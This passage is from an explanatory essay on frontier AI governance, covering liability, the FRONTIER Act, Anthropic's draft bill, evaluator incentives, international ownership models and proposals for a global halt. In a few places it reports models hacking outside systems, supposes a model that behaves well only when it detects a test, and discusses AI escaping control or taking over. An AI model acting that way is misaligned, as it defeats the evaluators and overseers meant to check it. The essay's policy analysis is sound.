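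Londono's writing suggests that the law should override state AI laws (preemption) and limit the government's own power. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) argues that experience with other digital technologies shows that a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londono (2026) warns that officials face few clear restrictions on punishing AI companies, which puts constitutionally protected expression at risk.

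The demand that federal law preempt state laws fits awkwardly with the rest of the free-market case. If competition between companies reveals which products work, then letting states try different laws might help show which ones are effective. The best answer is that a developer usually releases one model nationwide, so the strictest state can end up setting the rules for the rest. Even so, a narrow federal law that replaced California's and New York's frontier model laws could leave developers with fewer duties than they have now.

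### Safety work that benefits other people

A developer that harms its customers can expect to lose them, but much of the harm from a frontier model would fall on people who never bought it, such as the patients of a hospital that criminals had used the model to shut down. Economists call harm to people outside a transaction an externality, and neither the buyer nor the seller has a financial reason to prevent it.

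Suppose a developer could remove a fault from a model by spending $60 million on another month of tests. If it releases the model now, there is a 1% chance that the fault will cause $20 billion of damage to outsiders, an expected loss of $200 million, so the tests are clearly worth it for society. But if the accident would cost the developer only $1 billion in lost business, its own expected loss is $10 million, and skipping the tests saves it $50 million on average.

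Competition can make a developer less willing to run safety tests. If a rival is about to launch a similar model, a month's delay for testing might cost the developer $100 million in sales, on top of the $60 million cost of the tests. A company willing to spend $60 million to protect strangers may not be willing to give up $160 million. If a rule required every developer to run the tests, none would lose sales to a rival that had skipped them.

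According to Basu, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. This is some evidence for the objection, but it does not establish that competition was why they dismissed the warnings. Developers also have voluntary safety policies, so they do spend some money on protecting outsiders.

### Harm larger than a company can pay for

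Liability is the usual free-market answer to externalities. If a court would make the developer pay for all $20 billion of damage, the developer's expected bill rises to $200 million and the $60 million tests become a good investment. This works only if the victims can prove in court that the model caused the damage.

Relying on liability also assumes that the developer can pay for the damage. The shareholders of a limited company can lose only what they have invested. If the developer is worth $4 billion, that is the most they can lose, however much damage the model does. A 1% chance of losing $4 billion is an expected loss of $40 million, which is less than the tests cost, so the company again does better by skipping them.

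The leading developers are worth far more than $4 billion. Basu reported that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion and that Anthropic's share prospectus described a path to more than $2 trillion. Companies of that size could probably survive a $20 billion judgment, so for most accidents the objection now applies mainly to smaller developers, but in the worst cases it still applies to all of them. An engineered pandemic could cost many trillions of dollars, and a developer's valuation, which rests on its expected profits, would probably collapse just as the claims arrived. No lawsuit would be possible after an existential catastrophe, and Anthropic itself warned in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

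### Insurance, reputation and regulators' mistakes

Insurance could solve part of this problem. An insurer covering the $20 billion would need to charge at least $200 million for the untested model and could charge much less for the tested one. The developer would then recover the cost of the tests through a lower premium, and the insurer would have its own money at stake when it checked them. But a company that can lose only $4 billion has little reason to buy $20 billion of cover unless the law requires it, and compulsory insurance is a state control. Insurers also have almost no past AI disasters on which to base a price. Nuclear power had the same problem in the 1950s. Private insurers would not offer enough cover, so in 1957 Congress capped what reactor operators could owe and promised public money for part of the damage.

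Reputation can restrain a company faster than a lawsuit can, because customers, staff and investors can leave as soon as they learn of a problem. The evidence from OpenAI is mixed. On the day of the New York Times report, the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, also said it would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". This restraint also depends on outsiders finding out about problems, and if employees are afraid to speak, customers may learn about a fault only after it has done harm. In October, three researchers said OpenAI had fired them, and complained that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work".

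Defenders of private development can accept these weaknesses and still argue that regulators would do worse. People blame a regulator that approves a dangerous product, but seldom notice the benefits they lose when it delays a good one. In the example above, the month of tests prevents $200 million in expected damage and costs $60 million, so it is worthwhile only if the model's users lose less than $140 million by waiting. Regulators and developers could both easily misjudge that loss. Which mistake would do more damage depends on whether the regulator's would bind the whole industry and whether the developer's would cause irreversible harm.

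Regulation can also protect the largest companies. A $10 million compliance bill is trivial for a company worth a trillion dollars but could ruin a start-up that has raised $30 million. Mitchell made this complaint about state AI laws, although Broadband Breakfast noted that deregulation might also entrench the largest companies. Congress could avoid much of the problem by applying the rules only to the most expensive models, which start-ups cannot afford to train.

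The shutdown of Fable 5 in June may be an example of government error, if Anthropic was right that the weakness was limited. But the administration that ordered it preferred light regulation and had no licensing system for AI, so it used export controls, which were designed for other purposes. Having few AI laws did not stop the state from intervening, and it left Anthropic without an established procedure for answering the charge.

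## The case for private development under binding public checks

Many people who want private companies to build frontier AI do not want those companies to judge whether it is safe. They want outsiders to examine a model, and someone with legal power to be able to stop its release. They accept that rival developers try more designs and move faster than a ministry would. But a developer that has spent billions on a model, and knows that a competitor is about to launch, has strong reasons to read an ambiguous test result in its own favour.

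Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, drew this argument from the history of the internet in *The Three Challenges of AI Regulation* (2023), an essay for the Brookings Institution. He argued that the companies that built the digital platforms also made the rules for them, largely because the government failed to, and that their rules on privacy and competition suited their own businesses. He expected the same to happen with AI unless Congress created a specialist agency. Because he thought traditional regulation was too slow, he proposed letting companies help draft codes of conduct, which the agency would approve and enforce.

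Thierer considers the same decades a success. He and Wheeler can both be right, because light rules can let companies develop useful products quickly while neglecting people they have no financial reason to protect. Wheeler's argument also does not depend on executives being dishonest. Even a conscientious company has to decide how much risk to impose on strangers who have no vote on its board.

### Why have several checks?

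A single strong regulator is not enough, because everyone who could check a model has some weakness. The developer's own safety team knows the model best, but it works for the company that wants to sell it. An outside evaluator needs the developer's cooperation, and usually its money. A government agency can have legal powers, but its head answers to a president who may want the model released, or may want to punish the company that built it. Judges have more protection from the president, but they cannot test a model themselves and have to wait for someone to bring a case.

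The psychologist James Reason compared layered safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident gets through only where the holes line up. Safeguards therefore protect less when they tend to fail together.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that four checks examine every release, any one of them can stop it, and each misses 30% of dangerous releases. If their failures are independent, all four miss 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%, of dangerous releases. Now suppose there is also a 20% chance that all four fail together, perhaps because they all rely on the developer's test data and the data are wrong. They then miss 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.3⁴), or about 21%.

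| Checks in place | Dangerous releases that get through |
|---|---|
| One check | 30% |
| Two independent checks | 9% |
| Four independent checks | 0.8% |
| Four checks with a 20% chance of failing together | 20.6% |
| Five checks with a 20% chance of failing together | 20.2% |
| Four checks with a 10% chance of failing together | 10.7% |

Two independent checks do better than five that share a weakness. If each check misses 30% of problems, including 20% that all of them miss together, four checks combined still miss about 20%. Adding a fifth barely helps, while halving the chance of a joint failure nearly halves the misses.

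Evaluators can all fail to report the same problem even when they use different test data. Four evaluators who depend on the developer for their next contract may all hesitate to report the same awkward finding. A model that behaved well only when it detected a test could pass every evaluation that used similar methods.

Extra checks also stop more harmless releases. If each of the four independent checks wrongly blocks 5% of safe models, together they block about 19%. Supporters of layered checks therefore have to care about false alarms as well as misses, and about how quickly someone can correct a mistaken block.

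### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed attempt to write such checks into American law began as a much larger proposal, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it as a House discussion draft in June 2026. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill that overrode state AI laws, and Trahan wrote that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to act. Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call that the 269-page draft would override state laws on AI development for three years. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's safety rules closely followed those of California, New York and Illinois. Industry, civil society and labour groups all objected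 to parts of the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

In July the sponsors introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places heavier duties on larger companies.

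Every developer of such a model would have to publish a report on it by the day of release and tell the Commerce Department about serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Large developers, defined as those that have had revenue above $50 million over three years and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development, would also have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They would have to hire an outside auditor each year to check that they had followed it. This audit alone would be a weak check, because a company could pass it by following a bad plan.

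"Very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation. This evaluator would judge whether the company's safeguards are good enough and report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, at least every six months. It would have a right of access to unredacted records, staff and systems. It would also assess models the company uses only internally, which matters because a model can escape or attack other systems before it goes on sale.

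Under the bill, a model is "good enough" to pass if its expected benefits outweigh its expected catastrophic harm. A model with a 1% chance of causing $20 billion in damage could therefore pass if evaluators expected more than $200 million in benefits. The bill does not explain how to value the benefits or the harm, and people who gain nothing from the model may bear most of the risk.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the evaluators after finding that they are independent of the AI industry and that their methods are adequate. An evaluator would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This would give evaluators a reason to report faults. They would face little risk from lawsuits, because victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed evaluator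 only for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, and would have to prove that misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

The bill would not require companies to get permission before releasing a model. An evaluator who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary. With or without a referral, the Secretary could order the company to stop developing, releasing or internally using the model. A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm would have to come from the model helping with a weapon, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition excludes lawful activities of the federal government, so these emergency powers would be of little use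 against a dangerous state project.

A provisional order could take effect immediately if the danger left no time for a warning. It would last at most 45 days, and the company could ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

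No court could review the decision until the Secretary issued a final order, except to hear a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. A mistaken shutdown could therefore last more than twice as long as Fable 5's shutdown in June before a court considered the evidence. Even then, the federal district court in Washington could overturn the order only if it was unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion, not just because the judge would have decided differently.

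In exchange, the bill would limit improvised interventions by making its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue over any order issued on that ground outside this procedure. This might not have prevented the directive against Fable 5, because officials could have cited concerns about foreign access rather than an imminent catastrophe.

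### Anthropic's draft bill

In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that every frontier developer hire at least one qualified independent evaluator, and that federal law override state law only in "surgical" ways. The full framework, which Anthropic published alongside that summary, added that following federal rules should not by itself protect a developer from liability under state law (Anthropic, 2026).

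Over the following months, Anthropic gave a few congressional offices a draft bill based on the framework. Politico published the draft on 16 October. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and the developer could pay them a fee that did not depend on their findings. An evaluator who discovered an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the department, much as under the FRONTIER Act.

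Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) put this threshold in its headline, but the FRONTIER Act uses the same figures. The two bills differ much more over who decides. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to order a developer to stop, and the judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators.

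### Ball's private regulators

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, a policy analyst who advised the Trump White House on AI later that year, proposed a more market-based system. A government body would license private organisations to write safety standards and audit developers against them. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that joined and met the standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm that other people caused by misusing their models, unless the developer had been reckless, grossly negligent or deceitful.

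Ball wanted private organisations to write the standards because they could hire experts and revise their rules faster than an agency. He also thought lawsuits were an unpredictable way to set safety rules for a new technology. The government would review the private regulators periodically and could withdraw the licence of any that ignored violations.

The legal protection gives developers a reason to join but also removes some of their reason to be careful. In the earlier example, the threat of paying for the damage made $60 million of tests worth buying. If the company is protected from lawsuits over that damage and its private regulator does not require the tests, it can skip them and save the money. Ball's plan therefore works only if the private standards require at least as much care as the threat of lawsuits would have prompted.

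| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Ball's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties on large companies | Frontier developers | Developers that choose to join |
| Who tests? | Outside auditors, and licensed evaluators for the largest companies | Registered evaluators | Private regulators |
| Who licenses the testers? | The Commerce Department | Nobody; they certify themselves | A government body |
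| Who pays the testers? | The developer hires them | The developer may, if payment does not depend on the result | Presumably the developers that join |
| Who can block a release? | The Commerce Secretary | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Nobody; a regulator can withdraw legal protection |
| On what showing? | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage; a preliminary finding is enough at first | The same figures, which the department must prove to the judge | The developer broke the private standards |
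| Which state laws are overridden? | Disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting on catastrophic risks | The same subjects, and state power to suspend models over catastrophic risk | If Congress adopted it, lawsuits under state law over misuse of certified models |

Both federal bills would leave states free to protect children. Unlike the June discussion draft, the FRONTIER Act sets no date for states to regain their powers.

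### The dispute over Anthropic's draft

Anthropic had long argued for strict AI laws, so safety advocates were surprised to find its bill weaker than one already before Congress. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) collected the main objections. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI argued that evaluators without licences would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that a judge deciding whether to block a model would have to consider the harm that blocking it would do to the developer, its users and the public. The draft did not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market.

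Calvin also thought the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than under existing law. State legislatures and state courts could no longer suspend a model because of catastrophic risk, and the new federal route would be difficult to use. Hashim added that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe, however much the technology changed. If the law turned out too weak, only Congress could strengthen it.

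The illustration of layered checks helps explain the objection about judges. Four checks catch more dangerous releases than one if any of them can stop a release, but fewer if several have to agree. Suppose the Commerce Department recognises 70% of dangerous models, and the judge agrees in 70% of those cases. Only 49% of dangerous models are then blocked, compared with 70% if the department could act alone. Requiring the judge's approval limits the government's power, but also makes the government less effective as a check on the developer.

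Anthropic had good reason to want a check on the government after Hegseth's threat in February and the directive in June. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, told critics that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs guarding against abuse. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his reply at length. Cimino said the company wanted a court to act quickly in an emergency, as courts can over workplace and chemical hazards, but he accepted that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He added that the draft bill would leave the government's export controls and other national security powers in place.

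That last assurance is hard to reconcile with Stanciuc's account, in which no other agency or official could suspend a model. The two may be consistent if an export control that bars foreign users does not count as a suspension. But the June directive was such a control, so under that reading the company could face another like it.

Mowshowitz took the danger of government abuse seriously but thought officials should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards. A workplace hazard usually threatens a limited number of people, while an AI system that escaped control might do irreversible damage. He also noted that, under the workplace safety law Cimino had cited as a template, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order without first hearing from the employer.

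This detail suggests a compromise in which a judge could block a model for a few days on preliminary evidence, then hear both sides before deciding whether to extend the order. The government would need a judge's approval from the start, and the company would not have to wait up to 45 days for a hearing in court. The remaining disagreement would be about how much evidence the judge should require on the first day. For a model that could do irreversible harm, a low standard seems reasonable if the first order expires quickly.

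Cimino conceded that the wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough". He said a revised version would make clear that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's capacity to shut down a model. He defended the threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion as a copy of California's, but agreed it was probably time to reconsider it.

Hashim, one of its critics, thought Anthropic's draft better than the FRONTIER Act on the security measures companies must take, on what happens when a model escapes containment, and on the risks of AI systems that automate AI research. A bill that combined those provisions with licensed evaluators and a faster blocking power would be stronger than either.

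### Who should choose and pay the evaluators?

Bullock's worry about cheap audits applies most clearly to Anthropic's draft, but it also applies to the FRONTIER Act. Licensing can exclude incompetent evaluators, but each developer would still choose among the licensed ones. An evaluator known for awkward findings could therefore lose customers even if it broke no rules.

Experimental evidence on this comes from another industry. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the private auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), ran a two-year trial in which some factories were instead randomly assigned an auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements to check them. Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below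 the legal limit when the true levels were usually higher. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

The trial changed several things at once, so it does not show how much each one contributed to the improvement. Measuring smoke is also much easier than judging whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Still, the result suggests that a rule against payment by results, like the one in Anthropic's draft, is not enough, because an auditor who is paid the same fee whatever the finding can still want the client to come back next year.

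The FRONTIER Act includes one of the trial's safeguards by letting the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce an evaluator's findings. Congress could add the others by having the Commerce Department assign evaluators and pay them from a levy on developers. That would make evaluators less dependent on developers but more dependent on the department, which is a problem if officials want to punish a particular developer. Assigning evaluators at random would reduce the risks of both kinds of dependence.

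Finding good tests may be a harder problem than paying testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined OpenAI's plan for a federal framework and concluded that the plan's audits and severe-risk evaluations depend on methods that do not yet exist. Under the FRONTIER Act, each applicant for an evaluator's licence would propose its own methods. If good methods are not available, the Under Secretary will have to license weak evaluators or none. The department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would have up to a year after the first suitable evaluator was licensed to hire one. Independent assessments might not begin until 18 months or more after the bill became law.

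Another weakness of the FRONTIER Act is that the Under Secretary could raise its 10²⁶ threshold by regulation, but only Congress could lower it. As training methods improve, developers will be able to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, and some of those models may fall below the threshold.

### Where the proposals stood in early December 2026

Congress had passed neither bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the FRONTIER Act, and its last recorded step is a referral to two House committees on 23 July. Semafor reported in September that only one bill had a realistic chance of passing before 2027, a Senate bill that the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune were preparing. Its text was not public at the time. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will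 lapse and need to be reintroduced.

Ball's plan was a policy paper rather than a bill, and no member of Congress had introduced Anthropic's draft. On 7 December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he had not read the draft before it circulated and that his staff had gone beyond their task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 published a translation of his statement in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). Amodei admitted the draft would have overridden too much state law. He promised Anthropic would support mandatory testing and audits, evaluators with access like that of employees, and powers to delay or block unsafe models. He now said federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed. The FRONTIER Act would not let states exceed the federal minimum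 on disclosure, audits or incident reporting.

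## The case for joint projects, and the case for building nothing yet

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill would leave decisions about American models to American officials, judges and evaluators. But an engineered epidemic would not stop at the border, and about 96% of the world's people live outside the United States. Some writers therefore want other countries to own part of the leading project, or to help fund and run it. Others think nobody yet knows how to make superhuman AI safe, so neither a state nor a company should build it.

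### Bostrom's open global investment model

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that private companies keep developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) while people and governments around the world buy shares in them. In his fullest example, an American company called AGI Corp sells shares to individuals, pension funds and governments, including rival governments, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. Each share might carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes, depending on its class. Anyone could buy one-vote shares, but only citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI could hold the other two classes.

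To protect AGI Corp from expropriation, Bostrom borrows ideas from oil and mining companies that work under unstable governments. The company could keep some data centres and model weights abroad, and officials could promise in laws or treaties not to nationalise it or impose punitive taxes. Bostrom also suggests a remote shutdown system. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send signed messages to the company's American data centres, which would run only while enough messages arrived. If nine countries held keys and the computers needed four messages, any six countries could stop them by withholding their messages.

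Stronger corporate governance would include a board that meets more often than usual and has its own resources for oversight. Under the government framework, the host state could set safety standards, vet staff, and block a product or further development. Bostrom expects AI to change faster than officials can write rules, so he would have officials meet with the company regularly or work inside it. The last part is international agreements, though the company could start without them and add whatever states were willing to sign.

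Bostrom does not say whether there should be one such company or several. A single company could pause for tests without a competitor overtaking it, while several would limit one another's power. The version with several companies is close to the present situation, and Bostrom offers the model partly as a reason not to nationalise them.

### Why not copy the Manhattan Project, CERN or Intelsat?

An American national project would give the other 96% of humanity no share and no vote. Bostrom doubts that it would give Americans much control either. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew of the Manhattan Project, and Harry Truman learned of it only after becoming president. If a company built AGI under state regulation, the company and the state could restrain each other, and private investors would pay for the project.

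Bostrom supports the claim about fairness with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to nearly 1 (one person has everything). If all Americans shared a national project equally and nobody else had any of it, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's shareholdings. Both distributions are extremely unequal and would leave the poorest half of humanity with almost nothing. The open model's clearer advantage is that its owners would live in many countries.

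According to CERN's *Our Governance*, member states fund and run the European physics laboratory, each with one vote, and make most decisions by simple majority. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that Intelsat, which built the first global satellite communications network, belonged to member states that invested in it and voted in proportion to their use of it.

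CERN's founding treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research*, rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results generally available. An AGI project could hardly promise either. Bostrom adds that it would be very hard to prevent theft by staff from all over the world, some perhaps with diplomatic protection.

Intelsat is a better match because it was a business as well as a diplomatic project. Its founders signed the first agreements in 1964, launched a satellite the next year and had global coverage by 1969. Bostrom still prefers a company, because company law already exists, governments would not have to fund it, and wealthy investors would resist having their property seized. He concedes that other states might find an official partnership more dignified, and that it could make it easier for them to avoid American tax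 on their profits.

Intelsat also had an advantage that an AGI project would lack. European governments considered building a rival system, but Forethought reports that they dropped the idea because they lacked the technology. China can train advanced models, so it has less reason to accept American terms.

### A partnership of allied governments and companies

Haydn Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a much larger role for governments. The United States, its allies and private companies would pool their money and carry out the largest training runs together, at data centres in the United States under American security. Belfield compares this to the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin builds for allied governments that share the costs. The project would start as a pilot, expand if it worked, and later absorb the remaining private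 and national projects.

The table shows how Belfield ranked the partnership and the other two kinds of project on seven standards. A "legitimate" project is widely accepted as fair and shares its benefits broadly. A "non-adversarial" one avoids a race in which developers cut corners, and a "peaceful" one does not provoke a war. Misuse includes a government using AI to undermine its own democracy.

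| Standard | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | The US and its allies | One state | Private companies |
| Secure against theft | One state | The US and its allies | Private companies |
| Safe | The US and its allies | One state | Private companies |
| Non-adversarial | The US and its allies | Private companies | One state |
| Peaceful | The US and its allies | Private companies | One state |
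| Not prone to misuse | The US and its allies | Private companies | One state |
| Feasible | Private companies | One state | The US and its allies |

These ranks are Belfield's own judgements. He thinks the partnership is safer mainly because allies would want to see evidence before agreeing to a risky step, whereas a secret national project would not have to show them any. He also thinks a combined lead over China would leave more time for testing. But ranks do not show how far apart the options are, and coming first on five other standards does not help if the project never starts.

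Belfield expected the computers for a leading model to cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, more than almost any company could afford. American cloud companies have raised far more money than most people expected, so sharing the cost is now a weaker reason for a partnership with allies. A stronger reason is that the United States depends on allies for its chip supply, with ASML in the Netherlands providing chipmaking machines and TSMC in Taiwan making the most advanced chips.

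### Would a government keep its promises in a crisis?

Bostrom's protections would work best against a government that mainly wanted the company's money. Seizing AGI Corp would anger investors at home, and some of its assets would be overseas, out of the government's reach. A government that thought a model could decide a war would worry less about angering investors or missing some of the assets. Congress can repeal a law that an earlier Congress passed, governments can withdraw from treaties, and a court might award compensation only years after officials had taken over the data centres.

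Compensation also weakens the argument that wealthy investors would defend the company, because investors mostly want to keep the value of their shares. If the government offered a good price, many would have little reason to oppose a takeover, but foreign shareholders would still lose their votes. The remote shutdown system could prevent this only if it survived, and a government in control of the buildings could try to remove it. Few governments would let foreign states switch off a model that their armed forces relied on.

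The United States could also cut off foreign users without taking anyone's shares, because Bostrom's proposal leaves the host government free to restrict sales. The June 2026 directive against Fable 5 cut off every foreign user. If a French pension fund had owned part of Anthropic, it would have kept its shares while France lost access to the model. Bostrom accepts that rival states would probably continue their own projects for this reason, and claims only that a stake in the American company might make those projects smaller or less urgent.

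In Belfield's partnership, allies would rely on their power to leave. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. As Belfield notes, Britain and Canada handed over research and scientists, but the United States excluded them from decisions and denied them access to the bomb after the war. Allies that left an AI project could slow the next generation of models by no longer supplying chips and machines, but the United States would keep the current model because it would be running on computers there.

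### Who outvotes whom?

Shares with extra votes could let a few people control a company that millions own. If 1% of AGI Corp's shares carried 1,000 votes each and the rest carried one, the holders of that 1% would have about 91% of the votes. Even if every share had one vote, a country that held the maximum 20% could not block an ordinary decision on its own.

In the joint project Belfield described, US allies would probably have no vote. He considered unanimity, one vote per state, and votes weighted by contribution, but thought each risked deadlock or the US being outvoted. He expected the US government to make the decisions after consulting its partners, who could object or withdraw.

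The United States began with 60.1% of the votes in Intelsat, and the rules kept its share above 50%, so nothing could pass without its consent. But fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5% of the votes from other members, which meant winning over some Europeans. For some of these decisions, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay those decisions but not block them for good. New agreements in 1973 capped the American vote at 40%.

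Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts these rules. The United States would own 52% of the project, and eight other founding members would own 15% between them. Countries that agreed to stop training frontier models would receive 10%, and other investors could buy the remaining 23%. The United States could decide most questions alone, but major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members.

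Requiring the founders' agreement restrains the United States more than the two-thirds vote does. Only countries could vote, so if companies and individuals bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points. If the project counted only voting shares, the United States would have 67.5% of the vote and could reach two-thirds without an ally, but it would still need five of the other eight founders to agree. Forethought would also give the founders access to kill switches in the data centres and split the encrypted model weights among them, to make an American takeover harder.

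### How China steers private laboratories

China already combines private laboratories with state direction, without foreign shareholders or a treaty. According to The Cairo Review, the state registers models, allocates computing power, buys AI services, sets technical standards and brings private companies into projects with state-owned ones. Officials and the Communist Party can also give companies instructions through less formal channels. A private laboratory that wants computing power and customers therefore has good reasons to cooperate.

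The Chinese government could take over a laboratory more easily than the US government could, but it might damage the laboratory by doing so. The leading Chinese developers depend on talented engineers, contact with researchers elsewhere and the freedom to change products quickly. If a nationalised laboratory lost its best staff or had to wait for officials to approve each change, it could fall behind despite plenty of computing power. The Cairo Review cites China's policies on researchers' pay and a 2025 law that reaffirmed the role of private companies as signs that the government understands this.

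A takeover by Beijing would become more likely if an indispensable laboratory refused to help with military or security work, if a model caused a serious cyberattack or social unrest, or if China and the United States came close to war over Taiwan. An American breakthrough could also make a takeover more likely. Even then, The Cairo Review expects Beijing to try stricter licensing and guaranteed government access first. This forecast rests largely on official policy documents, which are weak evidence of how the government would treat a laboratory that openly defied it.

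China's arrangement keeps several developers competing while the state influences what they build. It does much less to restrain the state. A Chinese company that objected to an order could not count on an independent court or an opposition party to take its side.

### The argument for a halt

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rejects all of these arrangements for now. Barnett and Scher, who both work at MIRI, expect AI to surpass human experts at nearly all intellectual work within years or decades. Developers cannot reliably inspect or choose the goals that a model acquires in training. If a system far more capable than people had goals that conflicted with human goals, Barnett and Scher think it would take control and probably cause human extinction. This could happen whether a company, the US government or the Chinese government built the system.

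Barnett and Scher rate a US national project as a high risk for loss of control, war and lasting authoritarian rule, but a low risk for misuse by terrorists and other outsiders. They rate lightly regulated companies as a high risk for loss of control and misuse, and an internationally agreed halt as a low risk for everything except authoritarian rule, where the risk is medium. These ratings depend heavily on the assumption that superhuman AI is very hard to control. Barnett and Scher cite other work to support that assumption, and someone who doubted it would find the halt much less attractive.

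American nonprofits asked a court in November 2026 to stop work on the most advanced models, but Barnett and Scher want a halt that binds every country. It might last decades. Scientists would use that time to study how to control such systems, and people would go on using safer AI, for example in medicine. Barnett and Scher accept that there is too little political support to begin the halt. For now, they are asking for an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and equipment that governments would need to stop dangerous AI work worldwide if they decided to.

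Enforcement would start with chips. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of them, which are hard to hide, and very few companies can make them. Belfield counts one to three companies at many steps of the supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the items that nuclear export rules control. Governments would locate the chips and then monitor how their owners used them. In one method Belfield describes, an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip responds too late, it may be being used for an unreported training run, and inspectors could then visit the site. The auditor learns nothing else about the chip's work.

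*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would track chips, limit the computing operations used in training, and prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence. The research ban is necessary because better training methods let developers build the same model with fewer chips. If methods kept improving, ordinary consumer computers might eventually be enough, and governments would have to monitor far more people. Barnett and Scher admit that a government could abuse such powers. They think abuse would be harder under a treaty that several states enforce together, with the same rules for every member, than under one country's control.

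### Would a rival stop too?

The main objection to a halt is that a country that stops will lose to one that continues. Suppose two evenly matched governments each believe that superintelligence has a 20% chance of escaping control, whoever builds it. If both race, each has a 40% chance of winning, a 40% chance of losing and a 20% chance of disaster. A government that stops alone faces the same 20% chance of disaster and an 80% chance that its rival wins. Both might prefer to stop together, but neither will stop unless it can check that the other has too.

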